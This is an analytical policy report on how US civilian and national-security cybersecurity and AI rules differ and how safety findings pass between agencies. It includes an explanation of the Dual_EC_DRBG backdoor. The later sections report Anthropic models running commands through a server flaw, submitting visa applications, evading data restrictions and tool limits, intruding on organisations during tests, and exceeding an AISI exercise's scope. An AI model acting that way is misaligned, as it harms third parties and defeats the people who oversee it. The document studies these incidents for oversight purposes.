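A civilian agency first estimates how much harm would result if a system's information leaked (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity), or if nobody could reach it (availability). It rates each kind of harm as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating applies to the whole system. That rating determines which set of controls, or baseline, the agency starts from. NIST defines three security baselines and one privacy baseline in a companion volume.

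For national security systems, agencies follow CNSS Instruction 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). It adopts NIST's catalogue and baselines but keeps the three ratings separate. Suppose an air base runs a weather display. Its confidentiality rating is low because the forecasts are public, but its availability rating is high because pilots cannot do without it. A civilian agency would have to start from the entire high baseline, including controls that protect secrets the display does not hold. The air base would start from the strictest controls for availability and the lightest ones for confidentiality. In this one respect the civilian method requires more, though much of the extra effort would be wasted.

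In other respects the instruction is stricter. CNSS assumes that national security agencies have disloyal insiders, that skilled and patient attackers may already be inside the systems, and that NIST's baselines are not enough to deal with them, so it adds controls to the baselines. A further package of controls, called an overlay, applies to classified information, and other overlays cover spacecraft, intelligence work and connections between networks of different classification.

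An agency can drop a control if the risk it guards against is absent, but not because the control is expensive or the agency lacks staff. It has to record the reason, so that the official who approves the system knows which controls are missing and why. Managers also cannot lower a system's ratings to get a less demanding baseline.

The Defense Department evidently does not consider the national security standards lenient. According to DoD (2025), the department's guide to securing AI systems, an October 2023 memorandum requires all its organisations to use the controls in Instruction 1253, whether or not a system is a national security system. The department's payroll software must therefore use these controls, even though it is legally a civilian system.

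### Stricter cryptography

The two sets of standards differ most clearly in cryptography. NIST's main cipher for encrypting data, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and civilian agencies may use any of them. The NSA accepted 128-bit keys for information classified as secret until 2015, when it began to require 256-bit keys for all national security systems. It took the same approach in 2022, when it announced algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST's new method for agreeing on a secret key, ML-KEM, has three strengths, and the NSA accepts only the strongest for these systems.

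Civilian encryption is still hard to break. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A quantum computer could in theory find the key in roughly the square root of that number of steps, or 2⁶⁴, which leaves a smaller safety margin. An adversary can also record encrypted messages today and wait decades for a machine that can read them, a risk that matters much more for a spy's name than for last month's travel claims. Civilian systems also have to work with the public's phones and browsers, so a narrow list of algorithms would cause more compatibility problems for them than for national security systems.

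If someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind ML-KEM, all three strengths may become less secure, including the one with the longest keys. Some cryptographers therefore want to combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker would have to break both. The NSA does not require this for national security systems.

In NSPM-12, the White House made CNSSP 15, a CNSS policy, the standard for commercial cryptography on national security systems. A successor policy or "interim guidance from the National Manager" can replace it. The National Manager is the NSA's director, who can therefore change the standard without waiting for the rest of the committee. This allows a quick response if a cipher is suddenly broken, but it also concentrates trust in one agency. Most cryptographers believe the NSA misused such trust in the best-known case of a compromised federal standard.

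### Dual_EC_DRBG

In June 2006 NIST published four methods for generating random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and if an attacker can predict the numbers, even a long key gives little protection.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is not feasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and repeats two steps:

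- It replaces *s* with a new state, *s′*, which is the horizontal coordinate of the point *sP*.
- It outputs the horizontal coordinate of *s′Q*, leaving out the first 16 bits.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output, tries the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point *s′Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

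*d*(*s′Q*) = *s′*(*dQ*) = *s′P*.

The horizontal coordinate of *s′P* is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right, and the person can then predict every later number the generator produces. Nobody without *d* can do this. The weakness would have let the NSA read other people's messages while the same product stayed secure against everyone else, unlike an ordinary bug, which helps any attacker who finds it.

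Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. NIST had not explained where *P* and *Q* came from, though the researchers did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but a product that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. NIST left the method in place for six more years. The method was slow and developers had little reason to choose it, yet the security company RSA made it the default in one of its toolkits. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

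In September 2013 The New York Times, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had written the standard and planted the weakness. That month NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft guidance. The NSA has never confirmed that it held *d*, though Michael Wertheimer, its research director, later called the agency's failure to drop support for the method "regrettable".

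The damage extended beyond the NSA to the network equipment company Juniper, which had used the same generator in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced its *Q*, presumably with one whose *d* they knew.

So a civilian standard can be the weaker one, and approval by a civilian body does not guarantee its quality. NIST had full legal authority to refuse the method but had too few cryptographers able and willing to challenge the NSA's advice, a shortage one might have expected from Socolar's testimony about the 1989 memorandum. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's cryptographic work in 2014 concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. The case also shows a drawback of common standards, since a flaw in a shared minimum affects everyone who relies on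 it.

### National security systems in civilian agencies

Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* claims that civilian agencies defended their national security systems to a "much lower standard" than the military and intelligence agencies did. If so, the difference was in how well agencies followed the standards, not in the standards themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, works from the same standards as the Pentagon. Its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists Instruction 1253 and the overlay for classified systems alongside NIST's publications.

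People who know the field find the claim believable. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* (2026), Hemant Baidwan, a former chief information security officer at DHS, complained of "too many seams" between the organisations responsible and said that many agencies still have outdated systems, patchy logs and incomplete equipment lists. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told Security Magazine that the old arrangement had produced silos and poor accountability. Both work for companies that may profit from stricter rules, and neither compared measurements from civilian and military systems.

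The best official evidence is indirect. In NSPM-12, the White House told CNSS to set up a working group to "deconflict" the identification and inventory of national security systems in civilian agencies. It also ordered every agency to count its systems and report how many are and are not national security systems. These orders would be unnecessary if the existing lists were reliable, and an overseer can hardly supervise unlisted systems.

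No public audit appears to compare the defences of the two groups. This is unsurprising because, under the 2014 law, only an evaluator chosen by an agency's head may assess its national security systems, and the evaluator must protect information about their weaknesses. The claim of a much lower standard is therefore plausible but unproven. It also gives little support to the view that separate standards are inherently weak. The more likely problem is that OMB had no authority over these systems, and the defence and intelligence officials who did were busy with their own systems.

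### How firm the NIST minimum is

NSPM-12 requires national security systems to "meet or exceed" the protection level of NIST's cybersecurity standards, unless CNSS provides otherwise. Previously, NIST's standards applied to these systems because CNSS adopted them, as it did in Instruction 1253. Now they apply automatically when CNSS has issued nothing, and agencies cannot exempt themselves. This is an improvement for any new technology that NIST addresses before CNSS does.

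The exception is wide, however, because CNSS may adapt NIST's baselines "where appropriate" and the White House did not define the phrase. Suppose NIST's baseline requires both a badge and a password, and CNSS lets mechanics who work in thick gloves log in with a badge alone. Few people would object to that, but the same wording would allow CNSS to drop the password for every national security system.

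A second sentence may widen the exception further, because it makes NIST's standards the minimum unless CNSS specifically states otherwise "or a complementary CNSS issuance exists". Read literally, it could let a CNSS standard on cloud computing displace NIST's whole standard on the subject, including parts that CNSS never considered. The better reading is that NIST's rule still applies to any point CNSS does not mention, because CNSS has not provided otherwise on that point. An agency that wanted to save money could still argue for the literal reading.

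The law requires agency heads to protect their systems in proportion to the risk, which would rule out an absurdly low standard but not a mediocre one. Practice is more reassuring, because CNSS has mostly used its freedom to add requirements. Baidwan expects it to add more for classified environments, cryptography and the links between networks, a burden he described to GovCIO Media & Research as "necessary friction". An early test will come soon, since CNSS had until 10 September to review all its existing policies and then another 90 days to rescind or revise them. Instruction 1253 is an obvious candidate because it cites as its authority NSD-42, which no longer exists.

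The minimum does much less for AI safety because it covers only NIST's cybersecurity standards. It does not include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that also deals with issues such as accuracy and bias.

### What the AI rules require

The table compares M-25-21's requirements for high-impact AI with those of the 2024 framework and NSPM-11. The framework's requirements also applied mainly to high-impact uses, though its bans were not limited to them.

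| | M-25-21 (civilian systems) | 2024 framework (rescinded) | NSPM-11 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | No list, but agencies must stop a high-impact use that fails the minimum requirements and has no waiver | Nine, including some uses in surveillance, immigration and nuclear command | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, with a plan to reduce risks | Tests in a realistic context, plus an independent evaluation where practicable | "Rigorous" testing, with standard methods to follow |
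| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, effects, costs, an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk | Purpose, data, benefits, risks and ways the system could fail | None |
| Human oversight | Trained operators, and oversight suited to the use | Trained operators, clear responsibility and steps against overreliance on AI | Commanders and agency heads are accountable |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks on performance and harm | Regular tests and periodic human reviews | AI must be controllable, with no schedule of checks |
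| Redress | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Human review for federal personnel where practicable; complaint procedures for others | None |
| Publication | Inventories, compliance plans and summaries of waivers, with exceptions for the Defense Department | Waiver totals, added categories of banned or high-impact use, and oversight reports where secrecy allowed | None |

On several points the framework was stricter than the civilian rules. It banned agencies from inferring a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. The framework also barred agencies from using a high-impact system if tests failed to confirm that it would work as intended, or if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh"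 the remaining risks.

The framework also had weaknesses. Its bans applied to uses with a forbidden "intent or purpose", so an agency could try to defend a harmful result as an accident. The independent evaluator only had to be someone not directly involved in developing the system. The agency's chief AI officer could qualify, even though that officer's job included removing barriers to the use of AI. The clearest weakness was redress. An analyst whom an algorithm flagged for dismissal was supposed to get notice and, where practicable, a human review, but the framework gave no right to either to a traveller whom an algorithm labelled a terrorist. The traveller could only use whatever complaint procedure the agency offered.

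National security agencies had 180 days to start following these practices, so the practices were binding from late April 2025 until Trump rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026. Civilian agencies had until April 2026 to put M-25-21's requirements into effect, so for most of the year before that, only the national security agencies' deadline had passed. No public record shows how well the national security agencies complied.

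NSPM-11 compares poorly in the table, but the comparison is a little unfair because it is a short presidential memorandum, and Biden's 2024 memorandum also left the details to another document. However, Biden's officials published that document the same day, while six months after NSPM-11 the public has not seen the policy that should fill its empty cells in the table. The bans NSPM-11 contains are weak. Its ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, and the White House did not explain how anyone would establish that a model has an ideological bias.

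Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is less worried. He told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. He is right about the emphasis. The framework did not use the terms "steerability" or "controllability", and a requirement that people be able to correct an AI system matters more to AI safety than most of M-25-21's paperwork. But that requirement is hard to turn into something an agency can enforce.

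Standards for autonomous weapons are the main exception to this thinness. DoD's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software. It also requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No civilian rule covers anything as dangerous. But NOTUS reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

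### Testing a vendor for steerability and controllability

The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A buyer could turn that into tests fairly easily, for example by requiring the vendor to log every action the system takes, restore an earlier version within an hour, and provide a working stop command.

Suppose the buyer wants the stop command to fail less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be

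0.999ⁿ.

This falls to about 5% when *n* is 3,000. So if the command works 3,000 times in a row, the buyer can be reasonably confident that it meets the target, provided the trials resemble real use. That condition matters a lot for AI, because a stop command that works whenever a tester types it may not work when the system has passed its task to another program or when the radio link has failed.

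NSPM-11 supplies none of these numbers and does not specify who must be able to take corrective action. A vendor might be able to correct a model within minutes from its own offices while a ship's crew can only turn it off. The memorandum restricts vendors' power to alter systems that the armed forces depend on, so the government presumably wants to control corrective action itself.

Steerability, the ability to direct a system's "internal behavior" towards set objectives, is harder to test because that phrase has at least two plausible meanings. One is that the model follows its instructions, which a buyer can check by changing the instructions several hundred times and counting how often the model's answers change to match.

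The phrase could also refer to the calculations inside the model. Researchers can sometimes alter these directly. For example, strengthening a pattern of activity associated with caution tends to make the model act more cautiously. But there is no accepted test of whether a model's inner workings are directed at the objectives its owner set. A model that gives every answer the buyer wants may have learned only what testers reward. Many vendors also keep the inside of their models secret, so their buyers could not run such a test even if one existed.

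A steerable system can still be unsafe, because a model that readily adopts any objective may adopt one that an enemy has hidden in a captured document. A useful test would have to measure both how well the model follows its rightful operators and how well it resists instructions from everyone else.

The wording of the requirement gives vendors another defense. AI technologies must be "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so a vendor whose product failed could reply that it had designed the product with those aims. A contract with stated measures and pass marks would remove that defense. Without one, a product could be tested for controllability, and for steerability in the simpler sense, but it would be hard to say that the vendor had failed.

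The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with unintentional drops in performance and technical malfunctions as well as attacks. A model that began to misidentify vehicles for no known reason would therefore count as an incident. But the term does not appear again in the public text, so the definition creates no duty to report or fix such an incident. The classified annex may use the term.

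### Security guidance for AI

NIST and the Defense Department have both been adapting ordinary security controls to AI. In June 2025, NIST researcher Martin Stanley announced an AI overlay for SP 800-53 and expected it within a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025). Stanley wanted it to address attackers who fool a model or steal the model or its training data. That August, NIST proposed separate overlays for five situations, including an agency's use of a generative AI assistant and its use of AI agents, which can act on their own.

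Overlays of this kind could bring the two sets of standards closer together. National security agencies already work from SP 800-53, and under NSPM-12 a NIST standard for securing AI would apply to them unless CNSS chose otherwise. But an overlay only selects and adapts security controls, so it could require an agency to protect a model's training data from tampering without requiring anyone to check whether the model had learned something false from the untampered data.

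The Defense Department's guide has the same limit. Version 2, from July 2025, lists threats at each stage of an AI system's life and matches them with controls from Instruction 1253. Its list of threats relies heavily on ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI that the non-profit MITRE maintains. DoD warns that poor data security can train a model to make misinformed choices or give biased answers, which is a safety problem as well as a security one. The guide also recommends that system owners review a system's outputs at least every time they renew its approval, since an AI system may change while it is in use.

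The guide is advice rather than policy. Every DoD AI system still needs a security assessment and an official's approval, but its owners decide which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. DoD also states that the guide does not set expectations for how well an AI system performs, and refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and any guidance that individual organisations have written for their own uses. An officer could therefore follow the whole guide and secure a model without anyone measuring its error rate.

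Other recent guidance covers how to handle information. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the government's classification system, issued a notice telling agencies how to treat classified and other controlled information when they use AI tools (ISOO, 2026).

### The documents due in October

Two documents due by 3 October 2026 were supposed to supply much of what NSPM-11 lacks. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on putting it into practice. The other is a set of standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. As of early December, neither appears to be public, and no official seems to have announced that either is finished.

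The agencies may still have met the deadline, because they had to submit both documents to White House officials for review and the White House set no date for publishing them. Some of the test methods may stay secret. The Defense Department was issuing other AI rules at the time. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. That guidance covers how the department writes software with AI's help, not how it tests the AI itself.

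Even once issued, the strategy may do little for safety assurance. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the most critical AI systems, and it must establish baseline "AI security practices". These are familiar aims of computer security, despite the word "assurance" in the strategy's title. The test methods are more likely to help, because they could set pass marks for reliability and controllability. The director of OMB reviews the strategy but not the test methods.

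The White House assigned the Defense Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write the strategy, in coordination with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. Only the first three are assigned to write the test methods. The Commerce Department has no assigned part in either document, and so neither do its agencies NIST and CAISI, which test models for the civilian government and write the civilian standards.

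## Whether safety findings cross the boundary

Civilian and national security agencies have several ways to warn each other about flaws in ordinary software, although a warning can come years late. They have much weaker ways to report faults in how an AI model behaves. No public rule firmly requires an agency to tell CAISI, CISA or the developer when a model misbehaves inside a national security system.

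### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-documented late warning concerns a flaw the NSA discovered in an old version of the file-sharing software in Microsoft Windows. The software miscalculated the size of a list in one kind of message and copied in more data than it had set aside space for. An attacker could use the overflow to run any program on the computer without a password. The NSA's tool for doing this was called EternalBlue.

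In May 2017 The Washington Post reported that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. Civilian agencies, hospitals and the armed forces all ran Windows, so all of them were exposed during those years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking stolen NSA tools in August 2016, and the agency eventually warned Microsoft. The rest happened within four months:

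- On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix.
- On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that scrambled a computer's files and demanded a ransom.
- On 27 June other attackers used it to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data.

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and cost the health service about £92 million. Estimates of its worldwide damage ran as high as $4 billion. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

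The NSA's silence only partly explains the damage from WannaCry. Organisations had 59 days to install the fix before the attack, and English hospitals had received official alerts telling them to do so, but many did not. Still, the NSA seems to have warned Microsoft only because it had lost control of the tool. If it had warned Microsoft five years earlier, owners would have fixed or replaced most of the vulnerable computers long before the attack.

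### How the government decides what to disclose

The Obama administration set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a product's maker about a newly found software flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. On 15 November 2017 the White House published a charter for a revised version. Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, linked the charter to WannaCry, while Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) linked it to the Shadow Brokers' leak.

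Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participants within one working day. They have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them. A review board from ten departments and agencies weighs the flaw's value for operations against the danger to people who use the product, and considers the effects on business and foreign relations. Members vote if they cannot agree. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should normally hear about it within seven working days. If they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider at least once a year.

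Civilian departments have a stronger position on this board than on CNSS. Commerce, the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security all have seats, whereas OMB casts the only civilian vote on CNSS.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in a post that Threatpost quoted, saying no other country had one as "advanced, meticulous, and transparent as ours". In 2015 the NSA had said it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't account for severity, and a single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

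Reformers supported the charter but wanted a firmer legal basis for it. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst, welcomed its release in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), but objected in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that it was "policy not law", so any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2017, senators had introduced a bill to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

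The charter also has an exception for agreements with outside partners. Such agreements can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016, the FBI had paid an outside company to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Congress later required annual statistics. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years, so reconsidering a flaw evidently does sometimes lead to disclosure. But the figures don't include the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot check the NSA's percentage or tell whether the board is withholding something as dangerous as EternalBlue.

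The process, which appears to be still in force, probably misses most faults in AI models. It covers exploitable weaknesses but not the misuse of a product's existing features. If NSA analysts found that a certain style of question bypassed a commercial chatbot's safety training, one official might call that a vulnerability, while another might call it misuse of an existing feature because the analysts had only typed questions. Under either reading, the process would not cover a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug when nobody is attacking it.

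### Emergency directives

CISA's emergency orders do not cover national security systems, which may run the same products as civilian ones. In December 2020, for example, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, network management software that Russian hackers had compromised. At the time, the NSA had no equivalent power over national security systems.

In 2022, Biden's NSM-8 gave the NSA the power to issue emergency and binding directives, and required the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security to send each other such directives immediately. Neither had to adopt the other's directives, but each had to consider doing so and tell the president's national security adviser within seven days what it had decided and why.

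Trump rescinded NSM-8 in June 2026. NSPM-12 contains no equivalent duty to exchange directives, and provides only that the National Manager "may partner and collaborate" with the heads of CISA and NIST. CNSS may have kept the exchange in one of its own policies, but it has not announced this. Losing the duty affects CISA more than the NSA. CISA publishes most of its directives, so the NSA can read them, but an NSA directive may be classified, in which case CISA needs the NSA to send it.

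### Incident reports and inventories

NSPM-12 also orders new rules for reporting incidents on national security systems. The National Manager had until 11 August to recommend standards, including thresholds for which incidents agencies must report. CNSS then had 60 days to add them to its policies, and agencies have another 60 days to update theirs. If everyone used the full time, agencies would finish on about 9 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how the reporting system works.

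Incident reports will go to the National Manager or to the chief information officer for the intelligence agencies, for the Defense Department or for the government as a whole. The government-wide officer works at OMB, so some reports will reach a civilian office. CISA, CAISI and the companies that make the affected products are not listed as recipients.

The 2014 law partly makes up for CISA's absence. An agency with a national security system must share information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities with the federal incident centre, which CISA runs, but only as far as the standards for national security systems allow. When CNSS writes the new reporting rules, it can therefore make this duty effective or reduce it to almost nothing.

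The law's definition of an incident is another limit. It covers events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, and violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. An AI agent opening files it has no permission to see would probably count as an incident, but a model fabricating parts of a summary of files it is allowed to read probably would not, unless the agency's own policy forbade it.

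Agencies must also make their inventories of national security systems available to the National Manager. But the inventories only have to include the number of systems, so an agency could comply without recording which AI models its systems contain. If CAISI found a serious fault in a widely used model, the NSA might have to ask every agency whether it was running that model on a classified network.

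### The clearinghouse

In Executive Order 14409, Trump separately directed CNSS, the Defense Department and CISA to strengthen the cyber defences of their own groups of systems. He also created a clearinghouse to serve both government and industry. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and help decide which to fix first. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, and companies take part voluntarily.

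The order allowed 30 days, until 2 July, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the clearinghouse's launch to 14 July. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, was already receiving and ranking flaws from several industries.

Gold Eagle could spare hospitals and banks some of the delay they faced with EternalBlue, but only for flaws that somebody submits. The order does not require the NSA to submit the flaws it finds. Nor does it specify whether intelligence agencies may exploit a flaw that a company has reported but nobody has fixed. A company might reasonably want to know this before joining. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings.

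The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises two more problems. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and a federal store of sensitive information about models and threats could attract attackers. The Shadow Brokers' theft supports the second concern.

The main channels compare as follows.

| Channel | What passes through it | Who receives it | What can stay inside |
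|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Newly found software flaws | The review board, and the manufacturer if the board agrees | Flaws the board decides to keep |
| CISA directives | Orders to protect civilian systems | Civilian agencies and usually the public | Very little |
| CNSS directives and NSA emergency directives | Orders to protect national security systems | The agencies that run them | Anything classified |
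| NSPM-12 incident reports | Incidents above a threshold | The National Manager or a chief information officer | Lesser incidents, and details that CNSS rules withhold from CISA |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and fixes | The participating agencies and companies | Whatever an agency or company chooses not to submit |

Gold Eagle uses AI to find flaws in software. Its job does not clearly include finding flaws in the AI itself, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document.

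### Access to the Mythos models

An agency without Anthropic's Mythos models may find fewer software flaws to report. In April 2026 the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their systems before hackers had similar tools. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using the model, even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model, though CAISI was said to be testing it.

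CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, some seven weeks later, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the national cyber director's office had not set clear limits on how CISA should use the model. On 2 June, apparently before CISA had full access, Trump had ordered the agency to help other agencies, local governments, and small hospitals and banks obtain covered frontier models where appropriate.

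Officials have not explained the delay. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, so ignorance was not the cause. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) offers two possible reasons: CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and a source said Trump still associated the agency with its former director's defence of the 2020 election. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* adds that CISA was on its third acting director. By June the White House was considering a much bigger role for the agency, and officials discussed having it coordinate Mythos scans across the government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

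None of these reasons comes from the legal division between civilian and national security systems. CAISI is also a civilian body, and it reportedly had the model in April. But the division made CISA's delay more serious, because the NSA has no general responsibility for defending civilian systems and its early access did not automatically protect them. Anonymous sources told CPO Magazine that a CISA team later used Mythos to scan government software and found a "large number" of flaws. If so, the delay probably left some of those flaws unfixed for longer. The NSA could have passed on relevant findings in the meantime, but there is no public record of whether it did.

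In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to pull back its newest models. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, the next version of the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official said the NSA's red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

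The NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses it would want to fix in national security systems, and the lost access probably interrupted that search. Senator Mark Warner had said the NSA's director told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The same official said Warner had misunderstood, and that the red teams were testing internal networks with permission.

Divided oversight did not cause this interruption. Horizon attributes the controls to the Commerce Department, which was trying to keep foreigners from accessing the model, so the effect on the NSA looks accidental. Common safety requirements would not have prevented it, but better planning might have. For instance, the NSA could have secured its own contract for the model instead of relying on a company's early-access programme.

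### Incidents in a developer's own records

Anthropic has disclosed more about its models' misbehaviour in 2026 than agencies have about AI in national security systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency, but left the agencies' names and some details out of the paper to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

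*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) identified one of the agencies as the State Department. A model had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public website in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and a department official said nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

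The White House responded through the AI task force that Jay Clayton leads. The task force's leaders said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional", but they did not specify a penalty. The duty applies only to companies, so an agency that sees a model misbehave does not have to tell the developer or another agency.

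The victims of an incident often have difficulty noticing it. In July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations did not detect the intrusion until somebody told them.

Even Anthropic, which had complete records, missed a case at first. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three intrusions by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude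 review the 9.2 million it flagged, which revealed no further cases as severe.

A government tester can also be the first to report a safety finding. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The institute could share its findings fairly easily because the exercise used a simulated network. An agency that saw the same behaviour on a classified network would have to remove much more information before sharing its findings.

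### The same event on a classified network

An AI agent sorting files on a classified network for an intelligence agency might get round an access restriction and read files from an unrelated programme. This would resemble some of the behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October, but far fewer people would have to be told about it.

If the event passed the new threshold, the agency would report it to the National Manager or a chief information officer. CISA might learn of it through the 2014 law, if CNSS's rules allowed. Nothing in the public documents entitles CAISI to a report. However, Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, so CAISI could learn of the event informally.

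A developer might never learn of a safety problem that arises on a classified network. Such networks are normally separate from the supplier's own, so Anthropic could not search their transcripts as it searched 481 million of its own. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure applies to companies, which cannot disclose problems they don't know about. The public text of NSPM-11 does not fill this gap. The classified annex or a contract might, but neither would assure outsiders that findings reach the people who need them.

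Information moves more easily from civilian bodies to national security agencies than the reverse, because people with clearances can read everything that CAISI or the UK institute publishes. This works only while those bodies keep publishing, which is one reason the reported order to CAISI to stop releasing its findings matters to military users as well as the public.

### Separating the flaw from the mission

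Many faults have little to do with the mission that exposed them. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. Anyone who uses the model to test real networks should know about this. A military red team that saw the same fault could report it without identifying the network, the weaknesses the team was looking for or the reason for the test.

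A useful report would give the model version, its tools and permissions, what it did, how often, and whether any safeguard stopped it. The agency could leave out its name, the target and the original data. It could also reproduce the fault on an unclassified computer with invented files and send the developer the reproduction. If the fault did not occur there, the cause might lie in the agency's data or connections, and other users would have less need to hear about it.

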